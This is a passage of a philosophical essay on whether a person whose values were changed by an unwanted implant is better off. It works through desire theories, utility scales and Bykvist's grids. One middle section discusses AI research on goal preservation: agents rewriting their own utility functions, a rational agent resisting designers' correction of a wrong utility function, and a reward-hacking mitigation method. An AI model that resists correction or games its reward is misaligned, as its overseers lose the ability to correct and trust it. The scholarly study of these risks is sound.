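# By whose standard is an agent with corrupted values better off?

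## Corrupted values and the question of being better off

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Many philosophers think it depends at least partly on what that person values, so a life full of music goes better for someone who loves music than for someone who finds it boring. But brainwashing, drugs, illness or deliberate alteration of the brain can change what someone values for its own sake, as happens to some real patients. Afterwards, the person may be doing well by their new values and badly by their old ones. Philosophers have proposed several conflicting standards for deciding whether such a person is better off.

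### Terminal values and utility functions

People want many things only as a means to something else. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a woman who wants to inject her sister with penicillin because she expects it to cure her sister's pneumonia. If she expected the drug to kill her sister, she would fight just as hard to prevent the injection. Penicillin has only instrumental value for her, whereas she values her sister's life for its own sake, which makes it a terminal value.

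A change of belief can look like a change of terminal values. Suppose someone convinces a devoted mother that slot machines will pay for her daughter's schooling. She will spend her evenings at the machines, but she still values the same things for their own sake, and she will stop once she learns the odds. If her terminal values had changed, no fact about the odds would stop her.

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's survival gets 1 and her death 0. Her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, which gives 0.9 for injecting the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. The 1 and the 0 represent the terminal value. The instrumental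 value of penicillin comes entirely from the probabilities, so it would disappear if the drug no longer improved her chance of survival.

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between such numbers are meaningful, as the reference entry *Utility function* explains. Someone might score no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to each, would leave all her choices unchanged, and the step from vanilla to chocolate would still be 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla. She wants the ice cream, not utility. The number measures how much she wants it compared with other things.

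When a utility function represents a person's preferences, a higher number does not by itself mean a better life for her. The philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames the habit of reading it that way on an ambiguity, since economists also use "utility" for a person's good. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck may well have preferred that outcome to the one in which she lives and he dies. Her utility function then gives it the higher number, but it would take an argument to show that it was better for her.

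Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* traces how economists came to equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. Early in the twentieth century, A.C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of mind and measured it indirectly through people's desires, expressed in money. Later economists took the satisfaction of preferences to be welfare itself. That theory of well-being may be correct, but it needs to be defended.

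### Well-being and its three families of theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains well-being, or welfare, as what is non-instrumentally good *for* a person. The serenity of a Vermeer is good, but not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for its recipients, but it may or may not be good for the donor. Well-being can also be negative, as in a life of unending agony, which is worse for the person than no life at all. Most philosophers expect one account of well-being to cover every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps artificial systems.

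Theories of well-being usually fall into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Hedonists, such as Jeremy Bentham, hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, and they usually count only what one wants for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, someone who wants snow only for a skiing trip gains nothing if it snows after they have had to cancel the trip. Objective list theorists, such as Aristotle and Martha Nussbaum, hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

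Changed values pose a problem most directly for desire theorists, since on their view the values set the standard. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, points out that the problem also affects every other theory on which a person's attitudes matter even in part, including hybrid theories that require both something worth having and a person who cares about it. Strict hedonism avoids the problem, as do list theories whose lists leave out attitudes. On these theories, a change of values matters only through its effect on the person's pleasures or her share of the listed goods.

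### When values count as corrupted

In this section, an agent's terminal values count as corrupted if they were altered by a process that the agent did not control and would have rejected beforehand.

Bykvist's survey of the events that change people's attitudes helps identify which causes of change corrupt values. People choose some of these events, such as a career, a marriage or parenthood. Others result from other people's choices, as when a family adopts a child or relatives force someone out. Nobody chooses illness or old age. A woman who chooses to become a mother, knowing that this will change what she cares about, does not have corrupted values, however much her friends regret the change.

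Lack of control over a change in values is not enough to make it corruption, because nobody controls growing old, and plenty of people accept in advance that age will alter their concerns. Corruption also requires prior rejection, which means the agent must reject both the process and its effect on her values beforehand. A patient who would refuse an operation only because she fears surgery, and who would welcome the values it produced, does not meet this condition.

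Although "corruption" suggests damage in ordinary speech, defining it as a change of values for the worse would assume the answer. Anyone who agreed that a person's values were corrupted would already have agreed that something had got worse, so the argument over her well-being would become an argument over whether the word applied. The definition would also need a standard for "worse", and her old and new values give opposite ones.

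The definition by cause and prior rejection avoids both difficulties, because we can apply it without first deciding how well her life is going. It also covers cases that few people would call damage. For example, a miser who would have refused any treatment that made him generous might become generous because of a head injury, and end up surrounded by friends. His values are corrupted under the definition, but many people would still think his life goes better than before. His earlier refusal is good evidence of what he used to value, but it doesn't show whether those values have any authority over the life he leads now.

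### Ada's case

Ada lives for her daughter and the cello. An implant she would have refused if asked leaves her wanting only to play slot machines, which she can do without limit.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, sets out such cases in a grid. Each row is a set of attitudes that a person might hold, and each column is a life that she might lead. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. The higher number in a row marks the life that she prefers. For Ada the grid looks like this:

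| | Unchanged life | Gambling life |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior values** | 6 | −8 |
| **Current (corrupted) values** | 1 | 9 |

By her prior values, the unchanged life is good and the gambling life is very bad. By her current values, the gambling life is excellent and the unchanged life scores a 1, for the few games it would still include. For simplicity, both lives start on the day of the implant and last equally long, and her values stay fixed within each.

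The signs of the numbers in this grid carry information that a utility function does not contain. If we halve the numbers in the top row and add 10, they become 13 and 6. These represent Ada's prior preferences just as well as 6 and −8 do, but the minus sign that marked her horror at the gambling life is gone. Bykvist's grid keeps that information by fixing zero at neutrality. He does not assume at the outset that numbers in different rows can be compared, so 9 being larger than 6 does not by itself show that Ada has gained.

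Ada prefers whichever of the two lives she leads. Bykvist's own example is a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever he takes up. A grid for his choice might have 0 and −2 in the top row and 6 and 8 in the bottom row. The pattern is the same as Ada's, although he chooses his future and she does not, because a grid doesn't show what caused a change in preferences. Anyone who thinks the cause matters to Ada's well-being has to consider it separately, along with any pleasure, friendship or knowledge in each life that they think matters.

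In a variant of the case, the implant makes Ada gamble but leaves her hating that life. Under her current values, the unchanged life now scores 2 and the gambling life −5, while the top row stays the same. Both sets of values favour the unchanged life and disfavour the gambling life, so someone who judges by Ada's attitudes can call the change bad without choosing between the rows. The original version, with 1 and 9 in the bottom row, is the hard case because the two rows give opposite verdicts.

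### Three questions about Ada

Someone who asks whether the implant was good for Ada may want to know how well off she is now, whether she is better off than she would have been without it, or what she or anyone else should do about it. People often treat these as one question, but an answer to one need not answer the others.

Even if the 9 in the grid means that Ada's level of well-being is now high, it does not follow that the implant has made her better off. A person can be well off and still have lost a great deal, as when a good life replaces a splendid one. Whether the implant has made Ada better off depends on how her life compares with the one she would otherwise have led, which may differ from the life she led before. A cellist whose hands are failing could be worse off this year than last, yet better off than she would have been without treatment.

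Small differences in wording can hide a change of question. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) imagines a person who receives a watch and a ring when young and keeps both for life. The young self scores the watch 10 and the ring −5, and the old self scores them −3 and 7. Together, the two objects score 10 − 5 = 5 for this person in youth, while the watch alone scores 10 − 3 = 7 over the whole life. These sums don't conflict, because they measure different things. Moreno thinks the same ambiguity is hidden when we say that a period of life is "better for" someone and that she is "better off" in it.

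Something can also be good in itself for a person but against her interests overall. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. On a simple desire theory, eating it is good in itself for him, but it is against his interests when we count all the desires that his illness will frustrate. In the same way, an evening at the machines could be good in itself for Ada even if the implant had done her far more harm than good.

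As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications: one can hold that people are often mistaken about their own good and still forbid all interference with their lives. Even if Ada is worse off, whether a surgeon may remove the implant against her present wishes depends on the weight of those wishes, the risks of the operation and perhaps her daughter's claims on her. If she is better off, whoever put the implant in without asking may still have wronged her.

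Moral goodness is a separate matter. Ada's daughter has lost most of a mother, which is bad for the daughter, and Ada may be failing in a duty to her. Neither shows that the gambling life is bad for Ada. Aristotle would have disagreed, because he thought acting virtuously is part of what makes a life good for the person living it. On his view, Ada's neglect of her daughter would count against her own well-being too. But that is a substantive claim about well-being, which a hedonist would reject.

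## The agent's own utility function as the standard

One way to judge whether Ada is better off is by her own preferences. The economist John Harsanyi called the underlying principle "preference autonomy". In the passage Heathwood quotes, Harsanyi makes a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. If he is right, a utility function that represents Ada's preferences also measures how well her life is going, and other people's opinions of slot machines are irrelevant.

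### The case for letting preferences decide

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi defends his theory mainly against the view that only happiness matters. People want actual success and love, and would not settle for an illusion that felt exactly the same. They may also want some things more than comfort. Harsanyi mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Anyone who claims that the drugs would have been better for Freud has to reject his well-informed judgment about his own life.

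Harsanyi does not defer to every choice. If a man with pneumonia asks for the wrong drug, Harsanyi goes by what the man would prefer if he knew the medical facts. He also disregards preferences he calls spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's urge to wash again, because they conflict with what the person really wants. These exceptions might cover the variant in which Ada gambles and hates it, but they don't cover the original case, in which she need not be mistaken about the odds or anything else and has no remaining wish to stop.

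Harsanyi's test case is drug addiction. If a user decides after careful reflection that he is better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi thinks we have to accept that keeping it is in his interest. By the same rule, if Ada reflects carefully and still wants the machines, she is better off with them.

The resonance argument supports a similar view. It starts from the claim that nothing can be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to them. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's version, on which whatever is good in itself for someone must have some connection with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Connie Rosati gives further arguments for this requirement, but Heathwood suspects that many people accept it simply because it seems right. Suppose Ada's friends fill her house with cello music. It would once have delighted her, but now she only wants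 to get back to the machines, and it seems odd to insist that the music is doing her good.

Objective list theorists can reject the requirement. Even if we accept it, it only rules out some things as good for Ada, and does not show that everything she wants is good for her. It also does not help us choose between her two lives, because each resonates with the Ada who lives it. Without the implant, she would have kept her earlier values, and her daughter and the cello would have engaged her as fully as the machines do now.

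### The scale problem

The numbers in a utility function usually come from choices between gambles, using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. After the implant, Ada scores the unchanged life 1 and the gambling life 9, on a scale where 0 is a life she is neutral about. These scores mean that she is indifferent between the unchanged life for certain and a gamble with a one-in-nine chance of the gambling life and an eight-in-nine chance of the neutral life. The gamble's expected utility is 1/9 × 9 = 1, the same as the unchanged life's.

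Scores of 0.5 and 4.5 would represent her preferences just as well, since 1/9 × 4.5 = 0.5. Changing to these scores, like doubling the ice cream scores, is a positive affine transformation, which replaces each score *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is a positive number and *b* is any number.

But halving the bottom row reverses the comparison with the life Ada lost. Before, the gambling life scored 9 by her current values and the unchanged life scored 6 by her prior values. Now the gambling life scores 4.5, and the unchanged life still scores 6. Anyone who thinks Ada has risen from 6 to 9 needs a reason to use the first pair of numbers rather than the second, and that reason can't come from her choices. The diagonal view, which scores each life only by the values she holds while living it, depends on this comparison.

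Fixing zero at neutrality, as Bykvist does, helps a little. We can no longer add a constant to a row, only multiply it by a positive number, so a positive score always stays above a negative one. In the variant where Ada hates gambling, the unchanged life gets 6 by her prior values and the gambling life gets −5 by her current ones, so the unchanged life scores higher however we rescale either row. This assumes that neutrality marks the same level of well-being before and after the implant. In the original case both scores are positive, so which is higher depends on the scale.

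Economists face this difficulty when they compare how well off two people are. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends the nineteenth-century view that the difficulty arises just as much within one person's life.

We need something other than Ada's choices to compare the two rows. Setting the best life in each row at 1 would make her two lives tie, whatever the implant had done to her. To compare different people, Harsanyi proposed that we imagine having the other person's tastes and upbringing, and assume that people react in much the same way once we have allowed for such differences. He admitted that no observation could test this assumption. It is especially doubtful for Ada, because the implant may have changed how strongly she reacts as well as what she reacts to.

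Using a single row for both lives avoids the problem. Harsanyi does this in effect, because his theory counts only a person's present preferences. He thinks it therefore avoids the difficulties that changing preferences cause for other theories. But the two rows disagree, so the answer then depends on whether we ask before or after the implant.

### Preferences about other people

Even within a single row, the numbers may not measure Ada's own good, because people have preferences about much more than their own lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never sees him again or hears of it. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery made his life go better. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, raises the same worry about desires for other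 people's pleasures and achievements. It is easy to believe that I benefit when I get the experiences and achievements I want for myself, but much harder to believe that I benefit from everyone else's just because I want them to have them.

Harsanyi himself insisted that parents who make sacrifices for their children are aiming at the children's happiness, not their own. He meant this as an objection to hedonism, but it also counts against reading a parent's utility function as a measure of the parent's well-being. In reply to Harsanyi, the economist Ng distinguished preference from welfare, which he defined as happiness, and argued that people can have a pure concern for the welfare of others. The economist Amartya Sen used "commitment" for cases where someone knowingly chooses an act that will leave them worse off than another available act.

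The philosopher Mark Overvold used such cases to argue against desire theories, and Heathwood sets out his argument. An act counts as self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. If the act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do. If it is also informed, a theory that equates her good with what she most wants implies that the act is in her interest. Such a theory therefore implies that self-sacrifice is impossible, which is absurd.

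Overvold's remedy was to count only desires for states of affairs that cannot obtain at a time unless the person exists then. Ada's wish to play the cello passes this test, but her wish for her daughter to thrive does not, because the daughter could thrive after Ada's death. By Ada's prior values, the unchanged life beats the gambling life by 14 points. If 10 of those points come from what happens to her daughter, the test reduces the gap to 4. The bottom row doesn't change, because Ada now wants only to gamble. So under this test, the more a person's prior values concerned other people, the less they count against the change.

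That seems wrong for a devoted mother, and Heathwood thinks the test is too strict for a similar reason. Some sports fans want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and it is hard to believe that a victory doesn't benefit them at all. He prefers to count such desires and add up the satisfaction of each one separately. A mother can then prefer an outcome in which her own total is lower, so self-sacrifice is possible again. But this means that her utility function no longer measures her well-being, as in Broome's example of the mother and the truck.

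### Why agents defend the values they have

Suppose we set these problems aside and use Ada's own utility function as the standard. She would then choose to keep whichever values she has at the time. Before the implant she would refuse it, because by her prior values it takes her from 6 to −8. Afterwards she would refuse to have it removed, because by her current values removal would take her from 9 to 1.

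The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains this with a machine that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Because the machine still values paperclips, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and will probably keep the old one.

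Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want anyone to die and can foresee that he would become a killer. He would be content with the killings afterward, but that gives him no reason to take the pill.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows with a formal model that not every possible agent reasons as Gandhi does. In the model, the agent's action at each step has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. Every utility function gives each possible history of events a number from 0 to 1. An action's value is the expected sum of these numbers over all future steps. The agent multiplies the number for each later step by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that the near future counts for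 more.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent. In the table, *u*ₜ is the agent's utility function at step *t*, *h*ₜ is the history up to and including that step, and E denotes expected value.

| Agent | Value of an action at step *t* | Later actions that the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ₊₂(*h*ₜ₊₁) + …] | Those of its present plan |
| **Ignorant** | E[*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + …] | Those of its present plan |
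| **Realistic** | E[*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + …] | Those it will really take after any change to itself |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The name does not refer to pleasure here. Its best plan is to adopt a function that assigns 1 to every history. The sum of its discounted scores is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. No other plan can do better, because no utility function in the model goes above 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug through which it can rewrite its own utility function in this way, after which it gets the maximum score at every step and has no reason to win at chess.

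The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but does not account for how a change to itself will alter its later actions. It therefore rates two plans that differ only in such a change as equally good, and it may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its later behaviour correctly. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal plan, every plan it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. If a new plan would act worse by that function in some situation that might arise, keeping the present plan would have a higher expected value, so switching would not be optimal. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone because it can foresee that changing it would make it play worse.

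Before the implant, Ada reasons like a realistic agent and compares −8 with 6. A hedonistic Ada would compare 9 with 6 and ask for the implant. This brings back the scale problem, which the model avoids only by putting every utility function on the same range from 0 to 1.

Everitt and colleagues consider only agents that change themselves, whereas someone else gave Ada her implant. But they point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function to begin with, it will resist correction. Ada would resist the surgeon for the same reason.

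### When changing values serves the old ones

A realistic agent will sometimes change its utility function on purpose. Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent should do so if and only if it expects the change to make it "better off as measured by its current utility function". A real change can benefit the agent more than just behaving as if it had changed, because other agents may be able to see at least part of its utility function and may treat it differently as a result. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and destroy everything you care about, unless your values really change.

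Agents can also gain by agreeing with each other to make such changes. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Because they can now trust each other, both expect more of what they originally wanted. Then a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because under their mixed function the extra thumbtacks that peace would bring are worth the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maker has now failed as badly as it could by its original function, although it agreed to both changes. To prevent this, it should have included in the first change a refusal to make any later change that would be a loss by its original function.

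A kidnapper could put Ada in a similar position by threatening to kill her daughter unless she accepted the implant. Accepting might well be better by her prior values, and it would then be the kind of sacrifice that Overvold had in mind. "Better off as measured by" her utility function means only that she expects a higher score, so her acceptance would not show that the gambling life was good for her.

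### A test with learning programs

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging changes by one's present values to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Such programs can learn to collect rewards without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one simulated task, the program should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a large reward for behaviour that pushes the box down.

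Their method treats each new experience as a possible change to what the program values. When a reward differs enough from what the program predicted, the method trains two copies of the program, one with the experience and one without it. It uses the program's current estimate of reward to score how each copy would behave. The program keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

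Opryshko and colleagues ran each of seven simulated tasks ten times. Ordinary learning programs exploited the faults, while programs using the new method did about as well on the intended tasks as programs that learned from the correct rewards. But the check was unnecessary in five of the seven tasks, where freezing the program's early estimate of the rewards worked equally well.

The method depends heavily on the values the program starts with. It needs some early experience free of reward hacking, and without that experience it did no better than ordinary learning in the box task. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences. They prove that if the estimate is never off by more than ε, accepting an experience cannot lower the program's true performance by more than 2ε. But ε is the error relative to the reward the designers intended,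 so the bound is weak for a program whose estimate is already badly wrong.

They also tried comparing the program just before and just after each small learning step. This did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because the program's behaviour changed only once its own estimate had begun to favour the new behaviour. A person might miss a slow corruption in the same way. If Ada had come to love gambling over ten years, she might have approved of each small change by the values she had when she noticed it.

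### Choice and well-being

These models describe how an agent will choose if it evaluates its future in a certain way. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function because they assume that this function captures what its designers want from it. They call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since such agents maximise the quantity that defines good performance. Opryshko and colleagues likewise measure success at the task the designers intended. Their results would be the same if the programs had no well-being.

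An agent would also resist a change of values that was good for it. The miser whose head injury made him generous may be an example, and he would now refuse to become a miser again. Ada's two refusals follow the same pattern, so we cannot tell from them whether the implant made her better or worse off. Each of her utility functions, prior and current, determines what she chooses while she has it, but we need some other reason to use one rather than the other as the standard for her well-being.

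## Comparing lives lived under different values

The gambling life is far worse than the unchanged life by Ada's prior values and far better by her current ones. Phillip Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes the general difficulty. Our values change throughout our lives, so a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept at another. We could look for a rule that uses both sets of values instead of picking one as the standard. Bykvist has used his grid to examine the main candidates for such a rule.

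### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist starts from two ideas that seem to come with any desire theory. One is that a life is good for someone if she has a positive attitude towards it, and the other is that one life is better for her than another if she prefers it. Since her attitudes may depend on which life she leads, he states both ideas more exactly:

- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
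- **Dominance:** if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her.

Favouring something means being drawn to it in action, feeling or evaluation, which differs from preferring it to the alternative. Bykvist prefers having no headache to having one, but he is neutral about having none. Otherwise he could improve his life just by acquiring wishes not to have headaches and then satisfying them. So someone who prefers one life to another may favour both, one or neither.

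The two principles look harmless, but they contradict each other in what Bykvist calls Case 4:

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes while leading life 1** | 0 | −2 |
| **Attitudes while leading life 2** | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist gives only the numbers, but we can illustrate them with a story. A bachelor feels neutral about single life and slightly dislikes the idea of marrying. Marriage would make him more cheerful about nearly everything, so he would then feel positive about both lives but still slightly prefer single life.

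World-Bound Well-Being implies that single life is not good for him, because he scores it 0 while leading it, and that married life is good for him, because he would score it 6 while leading it. A life that is not good for someone cannot be better for him than a life that is good for him, so single life is not better for him than married life. But he prefers single life whether he is single (0 to −2) or married (8 to 6), so Dominance implies that single life is better for him, which contradicts the first conclusion.

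The proof uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether each is above zero, so it doesn't depend on comparing the rows. Bykvist also doubts that better-informed attitudes would remove the conflict, since they too could vary with the personality each life produces.

Ada's grid does not produce this contradiction. Both of her lives are good by World-Bound Well-Being, since she scores the unchanged life 6 and the gambling life 9 while leading each. Dominance doesn't apply, because she prefers a different life in each row. In the variant where she hates gambling, Dominance does apply, and both principles imply that the unchanged life is better. We need a further principle for the original case, and Case 4 shows that no consistent theory can include both World-Bound Well-Being and Dominance in full.

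### Relative and actual values

The simplest way to remove a contradiction is to make each verdict relative to a set of values. Relative to Ada's prior values, the unchanged life is good and the gambling life is bad. Relative to her current values, both lives are good and the gambling life is better. These statements are consistent, but they only repeat the grid in words. Bykvist objects that we wanted to know what is good for her, not what is good relative to some set of attitudes, and he treats this solution as a last resort. Someone who believes there is nothing more to know can accept it, but can then no longer say that anyone is simply better or worse off after such a change.

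We could instead defer to the preferences the person actually has, a view that Bykvist calls actualism. Ada has the implant, so the gambling life is better for her, by 9 to 1. If she had never received it, she would still have her prior preferences, and the gambling life would be worse for her, by −8 to 6. Whether the gambling life is better for Ada therefore depends on whether she leads it.

Bykvist thinks this dependence is a serious fault. Someone might prefer marriage as long as he is single, but prefer single life once he is married. While he is single, actualism implies that marriage is better for him, but also that it would not be better for him if he married, since he would then prefer single life. Bykvist finds it absurd that a life could be better for a person when it would not be better for him if he led it.

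Actualism also does not help people make decisions. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden will prefer whichever career he takes up, so he cannot tell which is better for him until he knows which he will choose, and by then he has nothing left to deliberate about.

An actualist can avoid both problems by letting "actual" always refer to the preferences people have in our world, even when we discuss other ways their lives might have gone. Since Ada did receive the implant, her current values would determine how good every life she might have led is for her. The life in which she kept her love for her daughter and the cello would score 1, although she herself would have scored it 6. Bykvist objects that such a theory no longer adapts to the person whose life it assesses, which was one of the main attractions of a preference theory. It also gives no answer about a child whom a couple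 could have conceived but didn't, since that child has no actual preferences.

Corruption makes this version of actualism look even worse. On this view, whoever put in the implant would also have changed the standard for judging the life he took from Ada, and by the new standard she has lost almost nothing.

### Preferences without scores

Many economists would give up World-Bound Well-Being. They see no need to call a life good or bad in itself and would say only which of two lives is better. On this comparative approach, single life is better for the bachelor in Case 4, and there is no contradiction.

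Bykvist replies with the example of a person who would score both lives at −20 while leading the first, and both at 20 while leading the second. She would be indifferent between the lives whichever she led, so a theory based only on her preferences implies that they are equally good. Yet she would detest the first life while leading it and love the second.

Dominance also causes trouble on its own once there are three lives:

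| | Life 1 | Life 2 | Life 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes while leading life 1** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Attitudes while leading life 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Attitudes while leading life 3** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

To compare lives 1 and 2, we look at the top two rows. She prefers life 1 in both, by 2 to 1 and by 3 to 2, so life 1 is better for her than life 2. In the same way, the bottom two rows make life 2 better for her than life 3, and the first and last rows make life 3 better than life 1. Her preferences in each row are consistent, but the resulting ranking is circular. Philosophers disagree about whether such a circle is possible. Bykvist points out that even if it is, it would be a poor guide to action, because whichever life she chose, another would be better for her.

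Even without these problems, Dominance would not help with Ada. The changes of values that are hard to assess are the ones that reverse the person's preferences, and Dominance does not apply to those.

### Adding up columns and rows

Adding up each column gives every life a single score based on all of the person's attitudes towards it. Ada's unchanged life gets 6 + 1 = 7, and her gambling life gets −8 + 9 = 1, so by this rule the implant has left her much worse off. But the totals depend on the scale of each row. Doubling the numbers in the bottom row would change the scores to 8 and 10, which would rank the gambling life higher.

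It is also unclear which rows to include. For every possible favourable attitude towards a life, there is a possible unfavourable attitude of the same strength, so counting all possible attitudes would seem to cancel them out. Suppose we include only attitudes that someone could bring about. A different implant might have made Ada score the unchanged life −10 and the gambling life 2. Adding that row lowers the unchanged life to −3 and raises the gambling life to 3, which reverses the verdict even though nobody used that implant. Bykvist makes this objection with a different example. He sees no reason why attitudes from a third life should affect the comparison between the other two.

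Bykvist also objects to counting the attitudes a person would have in one life when evaluating the other. If she would detest everything while leading the first life and love everything while leading the second, each column adds up to zero and the lives come out equal. Yet if she led the second life, she would love it and have no regrets. Bykvist asks why the attitudes she would have had in the first life should count against the second, if they are no better informed, more rational or more autonomous than those she would have in the second. If Ada's prior values are more autonomous than the ones the implant produced, there may therefore be a reason to give them some weight.

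A rule based on rows instead takes account of everything the person would feel while leading a given life, including her feelings about the lives she missed. Dennis McKerlie defended a role for regret in his comments on Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). His example is someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that did justice to his best ideas.

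In a simple version of this view, the value of a life is the person's score for it minus her regret, which is how much higher she would score the best alternative. Ada would prefer whichever life she led, so she would have no regret in either, and the gambling life has a value of 9 and the unchanged life 6. In the variant where she hates gambling, she scores the gambling life −5 and the unchanged life 2, so her regret is 7 and the value of the gambling life is −12.

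Bykvist shows that a third life can also distort this rule's results. Suppose someone would score life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20, whichever of them she led. If she led life 2, but not if she led life 1, she would also score a blissful third life at 100. This third life could be one that nobody can bring about. The value of life 2 is then 20 − 80 = −60, and that of life 1 is 0 − 20 = −20. Under this rule, the life she strongly favours is bad for her, and worse than a life she feels nothing about.

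He also thinks the rule counts regret twice. The numbers in his grid represent attitudes towards whole lives, so the score McKerlie's writer gives his life already reflects what it is like to have that career and regret the unwritten book.

McKerlie also suggested that it might be bad for a person when she favours something that doesn't happen, whether or not she feels regret. Ada mildly favours the unchanged life even now, so this might reduce the value of her gambling life from 9 to 8, which is still more than 6. But on this view, someone leading her favourite life would be worse off for each of the many other lives she would also have liked. Bykvist finds this absurd, since missing a good thing is not itself bad.

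### The diagonal view

Bykvist's own solution is to compare only the numbers on the diagonal from the top left of the grid to the bottom right, which are the person's scores for each life while leading it. One life is better for her than another if she would favour it more while leading it than she would favour the other while leading the other. Ada's scores are 9 for the gambling life and 6 for the unchanged life, so on this test the gambling life is better for her.

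The view keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance. In Case 4, marriage is better for the bachelor, by 6 to 0, although he would prefer single life whether or not he married. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, accepts that someone may be better off in one life than in another without preferring it at the time. Unlike the actualist's verdict, this one doesn't depend on which life the person ends up with. In the example of the three lives, the diagonal numbers are 2, 2 and 2, so the lives tie instead of forming a circle.

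The drawback of rejecting Dominance is easier to see in another version of Ada's case. Suppose the implant makes her enthusiastic about everything without changing the order of her preferences, so that she now scores the unchanged life 15 and the gambling life 9. She prefers the unchanged life both before and after the implant. The diagonal view nevertheless implies that the gambling life is better for her, because 9 is more than 6. Bykvist would answer that the 15 is irrelevant because it is how she feels about a life she is not leading. If she had led that life, she would have scored it only 6.

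Restricting Dominance to pairs of lives that are both good would exclude Case 4, which requires one life that is good and one that is not. But the restricted principle would still lead to the same circle, because all the numbers in the three-life example are positive.

Comparing the 9 with the 6 raises the scale problem again. Bykvist thinks we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

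The result also depends on Bykvist's assumption that all the attitudes in the grid have been "laundered", meaning that they have passed whatever tests a desire theorist thinks an attitude must pass to count towards well-being. He mentions that many theorists count only desires that are rational, autonomous, authentic and about the person's own life. Bykvist has good reason to assume that the attitudes are laundered, because he wants to show that changing attitudes cause problems even when nothing is wrong with any of them. But his theory then favours Ada's gambling life only if her love of slot machines passes these tests. Since that love comes from an implant she would have refused, many desire theorists would doubt that it is autonomous or authentic.

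If it fails, we have to remove the 9 from the grid and leave the cell empty. The −8 cannot replace it, because the −8 belongs to values that Ada no longer has in the gambling life, and the diagonal view ignores such attitudes. Bykvist's original model does not allow empty cells, but his later work on changes over time considers a person who falls into a coma and has no attitudes. He says that we either cannot compare such a period with others or should perhaps count it as neutral. For Ada, the gambling life would then be either impossible to compare with the unchanged life or worse than it, with a score of 0 against 6. Neither result matches her prior view that the gambling life would be very bad for her.

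### Two periods of one life

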